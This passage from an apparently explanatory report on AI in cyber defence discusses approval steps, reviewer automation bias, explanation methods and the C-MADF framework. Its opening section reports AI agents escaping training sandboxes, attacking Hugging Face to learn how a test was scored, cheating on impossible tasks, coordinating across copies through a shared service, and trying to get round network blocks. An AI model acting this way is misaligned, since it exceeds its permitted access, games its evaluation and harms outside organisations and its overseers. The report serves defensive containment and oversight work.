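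Anthropic has since tightened its monitoring and set requirements that outside testers must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it also reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

Irregular was also the contractor in cases at Meta and Google. A contractor with several customers can make the same mistake for all of them, so each customer should run its own test of the boundary, even if the contract requires isolation.

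The July runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, were different because the institute had deliberately left internet access on, so an agent that went online had not crossed a barrier. The safety of such a test depends on clear limits on what the agent may access and on someone watching its connections.

### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its sandboxes, another agent got out of one during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The most detailed account comes from allegations, untested in court, in a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers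 intervened.

Within days, OpenAI had also paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Since August, OpenAI had expected staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alerts were false. If the complaint is accurate, this run continued for far longer than that. Even 30 minutes is slightly longer than the average breakout time in CrowdStrike's figures. OpenAI said in August that it was working on a way to end tests automatically when staff do not respond.

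An automatic halt should be the default in a test environment. A wrongful shutdown wastes only some computing time and perhaps delays the work by a day. In the earlier expected-loss calculation, *C* is therefore small, and *W* includes damage to organisations that never agreed to take part. The monitor should cut the outside connection first, and people should then decide whether the run can resume.

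The complaint also says that OpenAI told investigators its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times, while it had publicly reported 27 such incidents. This suggests that the published cases are an incomplete sample, though the escapes were not necessarily successful attacks. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a company spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

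In the same week, OpenAI announced agreements that give four outside evaluators access to its internal models and systems. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Training a defender against a live attacker

The containment a test environment needs depends on the attacker that the defensive product trains against. The scripted attacker in the CAGE challenges only changes variables in a program, so it cannot contact Hugging Face. The danger is much greater when a language-model agent with real tools attacks real software on virtual machines. That agent needs the same containment as the ones in ExploitGym, even if the exercise is meant to improve a defence.

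Training a good defender may also leave its attacker with impossible tasks, which led to trouble at OpenAI. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, and that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

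As a defender improves, its attacker faces more tasks it cannot complete. The team should therefore limit how long the attacker may try, and reward it for reporting that it has found no way in. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. The attacker's reward should also depend only on what happens inside the exercise, or training may reinforce attempts to tamper with the scoring.

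Teams often run many copies of a training exercise at once, which also creates a risk that agents in different copies will find each other. At OpenAI, agents did this through a service that their sandboxes shared. On 19 July, agents from a different model also used material that earlier agents had left behind. Each exercise therefore needs its own supporting services, and the team should wipe them before the next run.

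The defending agent also needs containment, even though nobody has told it to attack. One of the first warning signs at OpenAI came on 8 May from an agent filling in a spreadsheet. It could not open some links it needed, so it tried to get round the network block but failed. A defensive agent that cannot download a malware report might do the same.

The team can leave the defender's safeguards on during tests, because it wants to know how the finished product behaves. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and controlling software from its products reduced the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. An AI attacker playing a determined criminal may need to run without some of those safeguards, so the barriers around it matter more.

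### How much realism to allow

A completely sealed test network has no real updates, email or cloud logins, so a defence that blocks the update server loses no points in testing. The fault may appear only after the defence goes live.

Every real connection is a possible way out of a test environment. OpenAI had given its agents access to a software service because some tasks needed it, and describes its controls at the time as a balance between security and usefulness. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. The team running a test benefits from the realism, while much of the harm from an escape falls on outsiders.

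A team testing a defence can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the capable attacking model away from real connections. The model works only in the sealed network, which has a simulated internet like a decoy network's, extended to imitate the update server and the cloud login page. The team adds real users and connections later, in shadow mode, where fixed scripts or human testers carry out the staged attacks instead. If the team runs the attacking model on its own machines, it also doesn't need a connection to the model's supplier.

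This leaves the defence untested against an adaptive attacker amid real traffic. That combination will first occur in live use, which is another reason to begin live use with a few machines and reversible actions.

Realism inside the sealed network can also make an escape worse, because the more convincing a fictional company is, the more easily an escaped agent can mistake a real one for part of the exercise. The team should state in the instructions which systems are in scope, and give fictional companies web addresses that cannot exist on the internet, such as those ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing. These steps make the mistake less likely, but they do not close any escape route.

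## Designing an approval step that works

Once a defence acts on live systems, human approval is often the last check on its most serious actions. Waiting for approval gives an attacker time, so the reviewer has to catch enough mistakes to justify the delay. Whether she does depends on what she knows and how the organisation arranges her work.

### What a reviewer can add

In the file server example, the analyst may know that the records department brought its migration forward by a day and forgot to update the change calendar. She may also know that payroll runs in an hour and needs the server, so isolating it by mistake would do more harm. She can phone the account's owner on the number in the staff directory to ask what he intends.

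*Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes the context that analysts consider before they act on an alert, including what the business most needs to protect, who its users are, which regulations apply and the political situation. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which analysts have not written down and may find hard to put into words. The paper proposes that language models learn it as apprentices, with analysts correcting them. If that works, reviewers will have less of an advantage over the models, so an organisation should periodically check what its reviewers still add.

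*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports a field study in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's alerts. Analysts repeatedly gathered evidence from several systems, but the final decision depended on local knowledge. The researchers built an assistant that collects the evidence and drafts a report, and left the decision to the analyst. They used it for their own alerts first, then offered it to experienced analysts for four months. An approval step can divide the work the same way, so that the analyst spends her few minutes on the decision and not on looking up the migration ticket.

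Local knowledge helps little if the reviewer does not understand the action. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief discusses ProPublica's 2025 report on Microsoft's "digital escorts", Americans whom the company hired to enter changes that engineers in China had written for US government cloud systems. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand the changes. The article argues that such review adds delay without improving safety, and that an organisation should either narrow the system's task until people can check it or admit that the system is acting alone. Organisations do face this choice, although the article supports its argument with examples rather than measurements.

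### Whether people and software do better together

To justify an approval step, an organisation needs to know whether a person and the software together make fewer harmful mistakes than the software alone. Many experiments instead test whether the software helps the person. For example, *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) compared people who worked with a language model on phishing emails and intrusion detection to people who worked on them independently.

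The evidence is mixed. Mohsin and colleagues report that their assistant, CyberAlly, cut false positives from 70% to 35% and investigation time from three hours to one. Analysts who supervised it also reversed blocks that it should not have made. However, the researchers were evaluating their own framework, and fewer false positives are an improvement only if the assistant does not miss more attacks. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues that Ghanem cites, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

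Human operators ignored most false alarms in Nyberg and colleagues' test, which suggests that a person could usefully refuse some of the system's proposals. The test does not show that a person would still ignore false alarms if the system had already recommended action.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that there are few empirical studies of how confidence scores and similar signals affect analysts' decisions, especially when one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other. This is true of containment, so an organisation should measure its own approval step, and shadow mode is a convenient time to do it. The organisation can give the same recorded cases to the system alone, to analysts alone, and to analysts who see the system's proposals, then compare how much harm the mistakes would cause under each arrangement.

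### How many requests a team can handle

Suppose five analysts do nothing but review requests, and a review takes four minutes on average. Each analyst can finish 15 an hour, so the team can finish 75. Requests arrive at random, however, and some have to wait even when the team has spare capacity. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives the average wait:

wait = *P*<sub>busy</sub> / (*nμ* − *λ*)

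Here *n* is the number of analysts, *μ* is the number of reviews each can finish in an hour, and *λ* is the number of requests that arrive in an hour. *P*<sub>busy</sub> is the chance that a new request finds every analyst busy. If *a* = *λ*/*μ* is the average number of analysts at work, then

*P*<sub>busy</sub> = *X* / (*X* + Σ *a*<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!), where *X* = (*a*<sup>*n*</sup>/*n*!) · *n*/(*n* − *a*)

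and the sum runs from *k* = 0 to *n* − 1. At 60 requests an hour, *a* is 4, *X* is about 42.7 and the sum is about 34.3, so *P*<sub>busy</sub> is 0.55. Dividing by the spare capacity of 15 reviews an hour gives a wait of 0.037 hours, or about 2.2 minutes.

| Requests an hour | Share of analysts' time in use | Average wait before review starts | Requests that wait more than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
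| 45 | 60% | 0.5 minutes | 0.2% |
| 60 | 80% | 2.2 minutes | 4.5% |
| 72 | 96% | 18 minutes | 55% |

A rise of one fifth, from 60 to 72 requests an hour, makes the average wait about eight times as long. The team can finish 75 reviews an hour, so 72 is within its capacity, but at that rate most requests are answered too late to stop fast ransomware. Waits also lengthen if one of the five reviewers goes to lunch while 60 requests an hour are arriving, because capacity falls to 60 and the queue tends to grow until she returns.

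Real waits are longer because attacks come in bursts. If 60 requests arrive at once, the average wait is 22 minutes and the last five wait 44 minutes. An intruder can also cause a burst by setting off harmless alerts across the network shortly before the real attack.

### The chance of stopping a mistake in time

An average wait does not show whether a qualified person was available at three in the morning. Kang and colleagues define an intervention probability that can:

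*P*<sub>int</sub>(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *t*) = Pr[qualified override within *τ<sub>O</sub>* | *s<sub>i</sub>*, *t*]

This is the chance that a qualified person could override the system within the time limit *τ<sub>O</sub>*, given the system's control state *s<sub>i</sub>* and the time *t*. The proposed estimate uses logs of when staff acknowledged alerts, tests of the override channel, and records of who was on call.

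Drills give the most direct estimate of how often staff can stop an action in time. Suppose the limit for stopping a server isolation is ten minutes, and the team holds 60 unannounced drills. In each one, a message tells whoever is on call to stop a particular action. The drill succeeds only if someone with the right training and authority gives the order within ten minutes and the order takes effect. If 51 drills succeed, the estimated success rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 92%. The team should also separate the results by shift. If 28 of 30 drills succeeded by day and 23 of 30 at night, the estimates are 93% and 77%, and the company may want to give the system less authority at night or put more people on call.

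Ordinary logs take less effort to collect but are easier to misread. An acknowledgement shows that somebody clicked on an alert, which is weaker evidence of human oversight than a successful override. Sending an override may also have no effect, as Rice and colleagues found when their simulator discarded orders to busy agents.

Kang and colleagues' test of human oversight compares the 95th percentile of override times with the time limit. It can miss the worst failures if the team includes only overrides that happened. Suppose staff answer 90 of 100 requests within the limit and never answer the other ten. The 95th percentile for the answered requests is within the limit, but the intervention probability is at most 90%. The team should count each unanswered request as late.

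The drill message says that the action is wrong, so a high intervention probability shows only that the operator could have stopped it. In a real case she also has to notice that the action is wrong. If she recognises 60% of wrong actions and can stop 85% of those in time, she stops about half of all wrong actions when the system acts first and she watches. This combined proportion is the *r* needed for the expected-loss calculation.

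### Why reviewers approve mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. An analyst with automation bias may see that the change calendar lists a migration and still approve the isolation, because the system has rated ransomware as likely. If her attention has lapsed instead, she doesn't open the calendar, because the last 200 requests were correct.

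*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on reliance on advice, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft with some or all of its features obscured. In most rounds, they gave an answer, saw a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct.

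Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the suggestion came from an AI, the predicted chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. After AI advice, people who had failed every practice round switched more than 25% of the time, while those with a perfect score switched 18% of the time. Telling participants that the AI had been extensively tested raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points, about half as much as showing them harder pictures did.

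These figures measure reliance more directly than bias, because the suggestion was sometimes right and changing an answer to match it was then correct. The participants were members of the public with seconds to decide, and they committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them rely on it less. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a short course on AI will make reviewers more sceptical. Practice at the task itself looks more promising, though people who did well in the practice rounds may simply have been better at recognising aircraft.

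Professionals may be less prone to automation bias when the work is familiar. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews 37 studies of AI assistance and counts nine that found automation bias and four that found none. Five of the nine used paid crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave experts unfamiliar tasks. Three tested experts on their own kind of work and found much weaker evidence of bias. These subtotals add up to ten, so the exact counts are unreliable. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on familiar work.

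Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people with no reason to review advice properly do the minimum. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways. Even an expert with a reason to review properly may do the minimum once the job becomes repetitive. An analyst with 60 requests an hour in her team's queue is under pressure to finish quickly, much like a crowd worker.

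Expertise also offers only limited protection against lapses of attention. Parasuraman and Manzey, whose work Ghanem cites, found complacency in experts as well as novices, and training and instructions did little to remove it. People watched the automation less carefully when it was consistently right and more carefully when its reliability varied.

Good automation can also erode the skills people need when it fails, as Bainbridge described four decades ago. A reviewer who has approved isolations for a year may not have investigated a file server herself in that time. The cases the system gets wrong are likely to be unusual, so she will need her skills most when she is out of practice. Ghanem recommends scheduling practice without the software and regularly measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch unaided.

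### Accidents in air defence

Air-defence crews have supervised fast machines for decades, and official inquiries have examined some of their worst mistakes. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

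The US military's inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role in the accident. The crew had expected an attack and misread the evidence to fit that expectation. They would have done better to trust the machine's data, so the accident is a poor example of automation bias, although writers often use it as one. An analyst who has spent the night fighting real ransomware could similarly mistake a migration for an attack.

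The Patriot accidents of 2003 fit the idea of automation bias better. In March, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing its crew of two. The operators' display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the aircraft did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly forces. The operators had about one minute to decide. The British inquiry blamed several factors, including overly broad criteria for classifying missiles, a probable fault in the Tornado's identification equipment, and training that had not taught the operators to recognise false alarms. In April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

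Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The crews' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made matters worse. The US Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance, found that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Blaming the individual operator for trusting it would therefore miss much of the cause.

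A more recent case shows that colleagues may not correct a mistaken commander. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. Both crew members survived. The US Navy's investigation, published a year later, found that the captain had poor awareness of the situation and that his team failed to help him regain it. It also criticised a lack of joint training with the rest of the carrier group.

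These cases show that putting several trained people in front of a screen is not enough to prevent accidents. They cannot show how often human supervision works, because inquiries examine accidents and not the occasions when a crew correctly refused to fire.

### Remedies for rubber-stamping

**Fewer requests** give reviewers more time for each one. The example team can reduce its load from 72 to 60 requests an hour by grouping those from the same intrusion, or by letting the system isolate laptops without asking. This cuts the average wait from 18 minutes to about two. Reviewers are less certain to use the extra time to catch more mistakes, since Ghanem's argument that they will rests on general research into complacency. Grouping also makes it easy to miss one wrong isolation among 20 correct ones, so servers and shared accounts should stay out of the groups.

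**Deciding before seeing the machine's advice** has better experimental support. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied more on AI when they saw its recommendation first, and decided more accurately when they had first formed their own view. Ghanem cites similar results from Buçinca and colleagues. For a containment request, the analyst would first see the renaming activity and the change calendar. They would then choose between isolating the server, slowing the account and taking no action, before seeing the system's proposal.

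A request itself shows reviewers that the system has proposed an action, so the team should mix in some alerts for which it proposed none. The method also takes time. If a review takes five minutes instead of four, the team's capacity falls from 75 reviews an hour to 60. That leaves no slack when 60 requests arrive each hour, so the team falls behind. The method is best reserved for serious actions.

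**Planted test cases** are fake requests that a careful reviewer would refuse. They measure how many wrong actions reviewers catch. They may also keep reviewers alert, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that people watch unreliable automation more closely. No experiment cited here tested planted cases on containment requests.

A reviewer's refusal rate alone is a weaker measure than her results on planted cases. Suppose 20% of real requests are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the wrong requests and mistakenly refuses 5% of the correct ones will refuse 22% of all requests. A reviewer who catches only 20% of the wrong requests, with the same rate of mistaken refusals, will refuse 8%. The refusal rate distinguishes these two, but a reviewer who refused 22% of requests at random would look as careful as the first. Planted cases would reveal the problem, because she would catch only about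 22% of them. The gateway has to discard planted requests even if a reviewer approves them, and the team should suspend them during a real attack.

Two approvers help if they make different mistakes. If each independently misses 10% of wrong actions, both miss only 1%. But the air-defence accidents show that people in the same room can share a false belief, so their mistakes may not be independent. The second approver should decide without seeing the first one's answer, and preferably work in another department. Kang and colleagues' choice of a security supervisor and the owner of the identity system as approvers makes sense for this reason.

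Requiring two approvals also stops more correct actions. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of them, together they refuse nearly 10%. The workload doubles too, so the five analysts could handle at most 37 requests an hour. Two approvals suit rare actions that would do great damage if taken by mistake, such as freezing every account.

**Sampled audit** replaces approval with a review of some actions after they happen. It suits reversible actions, because it cannot prevent the first mistake. Suppose the system makes the same error 20 times a week and auditors examine a random tenth of its actions. They have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) of seeing that error at least once in the week, but only a 10% chance of seeing an error that happens once. Nobody has directly tested Ghanem's hypothesis that audits catch more errors than approvals at high volume.

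**A second model** can review requests before they reach a person, but it may accept false claims. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested 11 language model configurations in 16,572 audits of program code, using true and false notes about the code. A false assurance that the code contained a necessary safety check lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that the check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it.

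In code audits, telling the models to treat assurances as unverified claims did not reliably help. Checking each claim in a separate step, then showing the model which claims were false, raised accuracy by 12 points for one model. Another model improved by about half as much, which was not statistically significant. A containment request can contain similar assurances, such as "no migration is scheduled tonight" or "no other service uses this server". The model reviewing the request should look these up in the calendar and the inventory before it judges the request as a whole.

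The second model should also do more than add its approval to the first one's, because a tired analyst may take two machine opinions as proof. It is more useful when it returns incomplete requests, merges duplicates and flags claims it could not confirm. If it can reject requests by itself, the team should audit those rejections, since one may have let a real attack continue.

An organisation that can adopt only a few of these measures should reduce the number of requests first, because most of the other measures take up reviewers' time. It should add planted cases next, because they show whether any further measure has improved the review.

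### When nobody answers in time

Every approval request needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody responds in time. Companies can easily confuse two levels of the ten-level scale of automation by Parasuraman and colleagues, which Ziadeh and Knoche reproduce. At level 5, the computer acts only if a person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. A company that treats silence as approval is using level 6, so its reviewer is on the loop, even if its policy describes her as in the loop.

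Treating silence as approval is reasonable for an action that the system could safely take alone. For a serious action, it removes human review when that review matters most, because analysts are most likely to miss a deadline when they are overloaded. An intruder who wants the company to freeze every account could set off enough false alerts to fill the analysts' queue and wait for the deadline to pass.

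Treating silence as refusal avoids that, but lets a real attack continue. A better rule for the file server is to limit the suspicious account's renaming immediately and keep trying to reach someone. If the analyst on call does not answer within five minutes, the system contacts a second analyst, and after ten minutes the supervisor. It never isolates the server on its own. The limit should stay in place until someone answers, even if such limits normally expire, because lifting it would let ransomware return to full speed.

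An approval should also expire, because the migration team may have reported in the meantime that it did the renaming. Before acting on a late approval, the system should recheck the target, the evidence and the envelope, and ask again if any has changed.

The log should record unanswered requests as unanswered, not as approved or refused. If their number rises, the company needs more reviewers or fewer requests. Until then, it should withdraw the system's authority to propose actions that nobody is available to review.

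## Giving reviewers explanations they can check

A reviewer who answers in time still has to decide from whatever the request contains. If it contains only the system's conclusion, she has to either accept it or investigate from scratch. A good explanation lets her check a few specific facts instead.

### Three questions about a proposal

A reviewer may want to know why the system flagged activity as a possible attack, why it chose this action over others, and what will happen if she approves or refuses it. Many explanations cover only the first of these.

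Suppose files on the file server are being renamed as part of the records department's migration, which the change calendar still lists for tomorrow. The system has slowed the account doing the renaming and now proposes to isolate the server. Both explanations below are accurate.

| Question | Poor explanation | Good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Why does this look like an attack? | Ransomware, 94% confidence. Main factors: rename rate and file contents. No migration scheduled tonight. | One account was renaming 4,000 files a minute, and the contents now look random. The calendar lists a migration by the same account tomorrow night. Nobody has contacted the records department. |
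| Why isolate the server? | Isolation is the recommended response to ransomware. | Isolation would also stop a second account. Freezing this account would not, but it would keep the server available. |
| What happens next? | Isolation will contain the threat. | If you approve, everyone loses the server, including payroll, which needs it in an hour. Staff would have to restart an interrupted migration. If you refuse, the account stays limited to 50 renames a minute. |

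No migration is scheduled tonight, but the analyst also needs to know that one is scheduled for tomorrow. She can then settle the matter in a minute by phoning the records department. The 94% figure is of little use to her without the record of similar past alerts.

An explanation of what approving or refusing an action would do is a forecast about the network. The detector cannot supply it, so it has to come from the inventory, the job schedule and tests on a copy of the network. If nobody has recorded that payroll uses the file server, the explanation will leave payroll out. The explanation should therefore give the date someone last checked the list of dependent services.

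### How systems produce explanations

In a fixed playbook, the rule that triggers an action also explains it. If a rule freezes any account that makes more than 500 renames a minute, the rename rate is the actual cause of the freeze. But the 18 security practitioners interviewed by Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues in *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* found rules hard to interpret when they were complex or when someone else had written them.

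Learned detectors usually need a separate method to explain a decision after it is made. The most common methods score each input by how much it affected the result. SHAP, one of these, uses Shapley values from game theory. Suppose a detector's alarm score is 0.10 when nothing is unusual, 0.50 when only the rename rate is unusual, 0.40 when only the file contents are, and 0.90 when both are. Adding the rename rate raises the score by 0.40 if it comes first and by 0.50 if it comes after the contents. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The contents get 0.35 by the same method, and the two values add up to the whole rise of 0.80. With many inputs there are too many orders to try, so software usually estimates the values.

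These values show, at least approximately, how the detector's output depends on its inputs, but they do not show what caused the renaming. A migration tool that compresses files could produce the same values as ransomware. An input the detector never received, such as the change calendar, gets no value, and the list of scores does not show that it is missing.

Input scores can also repeat what an analyst already sees. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) illustrates eight explanation methods on one log entry, a failed login for a non-existent user called "admin". Most of them highlight the username, the failed login or the address it came from.

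A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision, for example "with a migration on tonight's calendar, the system would have waited". Engineers can check whether this is true by changing the input and rerunning the model. The explanation also shows the analyst which fact to look up. For this reason, the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes counterfactuals as particularly suitable for security teams.

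Engineers can train a simpler model, often a small decision tree, to imitate a learned policy. This copy offers a plausible account of the policy's behaviour, but its accuracy is easy to overstate. Dudman and Bull's defender acted only 6 to 7% of the time, so a copy that always did nothing would agree with it in about 93% of cases without explaining any of its actions. Engineers should measure agreement in the situations where the policy acted, and the interface should withhold the copy's explanation whenever the copy and the policy disagree about the current case. Often a learned policy chooses an action simply because it has the highest predicted reward. Knowing this helps an engineer who wants to correct the reward, but it doesn't help an analyst decide what to do about a particular server.

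A causal graph represents which events cause others. For example, one arrow might link a script starting to files being renamed, and another might link the renaming to increased load on a disk. The graph explains the system's decision only if the system used it to decide. The arrows may also be wrong, because software often infers them from past logs.

A language model can answer all three questions fluently, but Liu and Gao, citing earlier research, note that its stated reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer. A reviewer should therefore check the written reasons even when the conclusion is right.

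The person approving an action often needs accurate facts about the network more than she needs to know the true cause of the system's decision. An accurate list of input scores may not let her tell ransomware from a migration, while a language model's account may help if each claim in it links to a record she can open. An engineer investigating repeated mistakes has more need of the true cause, because correcting the model requires knowing what drove its decisions.

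### C-MADF, a system that scores its own explanations

In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) propose the Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework (C-MADF), a system that uses the quality of its explanation to decide whether it may act.

The software begins by learning a causal graph from past logs. It links every pair of variables, such as logins, running programs and network traffic, then removes the link between any two that are statistically independent once it accounts for some of the others. On a file server, for instance, file renaming and disk load may rise together only because a migration script causes both. The software removes the link between them once it accounts for the script. Further rules give directions to the remaining links.

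The software then turns the graph into a map of permitted steps in an investigation, from the first alert through gathering evidence to containment. At each stage, the system gives zero probability to any of its 18 possible actions that the map rules out, so it can't go from an alert to containment without collecting evidence first. Where a link in the graph is uncertain, the system may still take the step, but under closer monitoring and possibly with a referral to a person.

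Zhang and colleagues prove that if the probability of following a false link is at most *ρ* at each step, an investigation of *T* steps contains at most *ρT* invalid steps on average. With *ρ* = 0.02, a ten-step investigation would contain at most 0.2 invalid steps on average. However, calculating *ρ* requires knowing the correct graph, so an organisation can't work out this limit from its own logs.

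Two learned policies then assess the permitted actions. The Blue policy earns most of its reward by stopping verified attacks, while the Red policy earns most of its reward by opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. Despite its name, Red does not play the attacker. The system measures how far the two disagree, and one of the measures Zhang and colleagues suggest is the total variation distance:

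*D* = ½ Σ |π<sub>Blue</sub>(*a*) − π<sub>Red</sub>(*a*)|

The sum runs over all actions *a*. Suppose Blue gives a 70% probability to isolating the server, 20% to slowing the account and 10% to gathering evidence, while Red gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. Then *D* = ½(0.6 + 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Finally, the system calculates an Explainability–Transparency Score:

ETS = *w*<sub>1</sub> · Clarity + *w*<sub>2</sub> · Completeness + *w*<sub>3</sub> · Confidence

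The weights add up to 1. Clarity is higher when a few inputs dominate the decision and when small changes to the inputs don't change the ranking of actions. Completeness is higher when training included many similar situations. Confidence is higher when Blue ranks one action clearly above the others and Red agrees. If the ETS falls below one threshold, or the disagreement exceeds another, the system refers the case to a reviewer, who sees the actions each policy ranks highest, the evidence for and against, the degree of disagreement, and the expected cost and effect of each action. In principle, this display covers all three of the reviewer's questions.

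In the published procedure, however, the system calculates the ETS after it has simulated or executed the action. If it has already isolated the server, the referral comes too late for a reviewer to approve the action. Developers should either calculate the score first or make sure the system only simulates the action before scoring it.

Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of laboratory traffic from internet-connected devices. The task was to classify each case as an attack or harmless. They compared the full system with three existing detectors and with versions of C-MADF that each lacked one part. The figures are averages over three runs.

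| System | Harmless cases classified as attacks | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the three existing detectors | 8.4% | 94.1% |
| Full C-MADF | 1.8% | 96.1% |
| C-MADF without the causal model | 59.4% | 95.9% |
| C-MADF without the Red policy | 21.2% | 96.3% |
| C-MADF without the Blue policy | 25.1% | 97.2% |

The full system performed best overall, and removing the causal model reduced performance by far the most. The results for the two policies, Blue and Red, are harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues credit Blue with keeping the system sensitive to attacks, but the system detected slightly more attacks without it. Red, supposedly the cautious policy, raised more false alarms on its own than Blue did. Combining the policies evidently helped on this dataset, though perhaps not for the reasons they give.

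The reported precision, the share of alarms that were real attacks, was 99.7%. The published rates imply that about 85% of the test cases were attacks, far more than most companies would see. If only 1% of cases were attacks and the error rates stayed the same, 10,000 cases would produce about 96 correct alarms and 178 false ones, so only about 35% of the alarms would be real.

The evidence for the explanation score is weaker. Zhang and colleagues state that it was higher when the causal evidence was strong and the two policies agreed, but give no figures. Agreement between the policies is also a component of the score, so some of that relationship is built in. If both policies learned from data that contained no migrations, they could confidently make the same mistake, and the system would be more likely to act alone.

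No people took part in the tests. The score measures the system's own reliability, so a high value does not mean that an analyst would understand the explanation. Zhang and colleagues list decision time, override frequency and mental workload as outcomes for future studies to measure.

### What analysts ask for

Mink and colleagues showed 18 practitioners four kinds of explanation: highlighted inputs, a confidence figure, similar past cases, and the history of the suspicious file or address. Between 14 and 16 participants thought each kind would help, while two thought none would meet their needs. Ten wanted to check whether the model was correct, and nine wanted to understand the security event. Nobody mentioned the confidence figure as a way to understand the event.

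Participants preferred similar cases from recent months and from their own network. They were more divided about advice on what to do next. One wanted to know which addresses and ports to block but thought such specific advice was risky, because a wrong instruction could make things worse. Another saw little need for advice on next steps, since his organisation's managers had already approved playbooks for common incidents.

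Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 analysts and interviewed 24. Analysts wanted a short summary, signs of compromise such as a known malicious domain, and clear next steps. They rarely mentioned using detailed input scores or charts during live work. They also wanted local context, such as how valuable a machine was and what its user normally did. One manager said that a confidence percentage would mean more if he could see how the system had arrived at it.

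Rastogi and colleagues propose showing junior analysts a brief summary and giving senior analysts access to more detail. In their example, a junior analyst sees that a machine has contacted a known malicious address and is advised to quarantine it. The summary includes no evidence against an attack and no information about what quarantine would interrupt. The researchers warn that junior analysts may blindly trust an authoritative explanation they don't fully understand. A short summary is sensible, but whoever approves the action, junior or senior, needs to be able to open the evidence.

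These interviews and surveys record what analysts say they want, which may differ from what improves their decisions. Analysts in Rastogi and colleagues' study were willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This is concerning because an explanation can seem relevant and still support the wrong action. Some of Mink and colleagues' participants feared this, and one described an analyst who dismisses a real attack because a wrong explanation makes it look like a false alarm.

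There are fewer experiments. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes a controlled study comparing written reasons, confidence displays, counterfactuals and combinations of them. The style of explanation affected practitioners' accuracy, their workload and how well their trust matched the system's reliability. These differences don't by themselves show that any style is better than no explanation.

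The test of *ContextBuddy* (2025), an assistant for investigating intrusion alerts, includes that missing comparison. It measures the accuracy and speed of people who work alone, consult the assistant once, or consult it repeatedly. However, it evaluates the assistant as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of the explanations. Neither experiment shows how often an explanation leads analysts to approve a harmful containment action.

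### When explanations improve decisions

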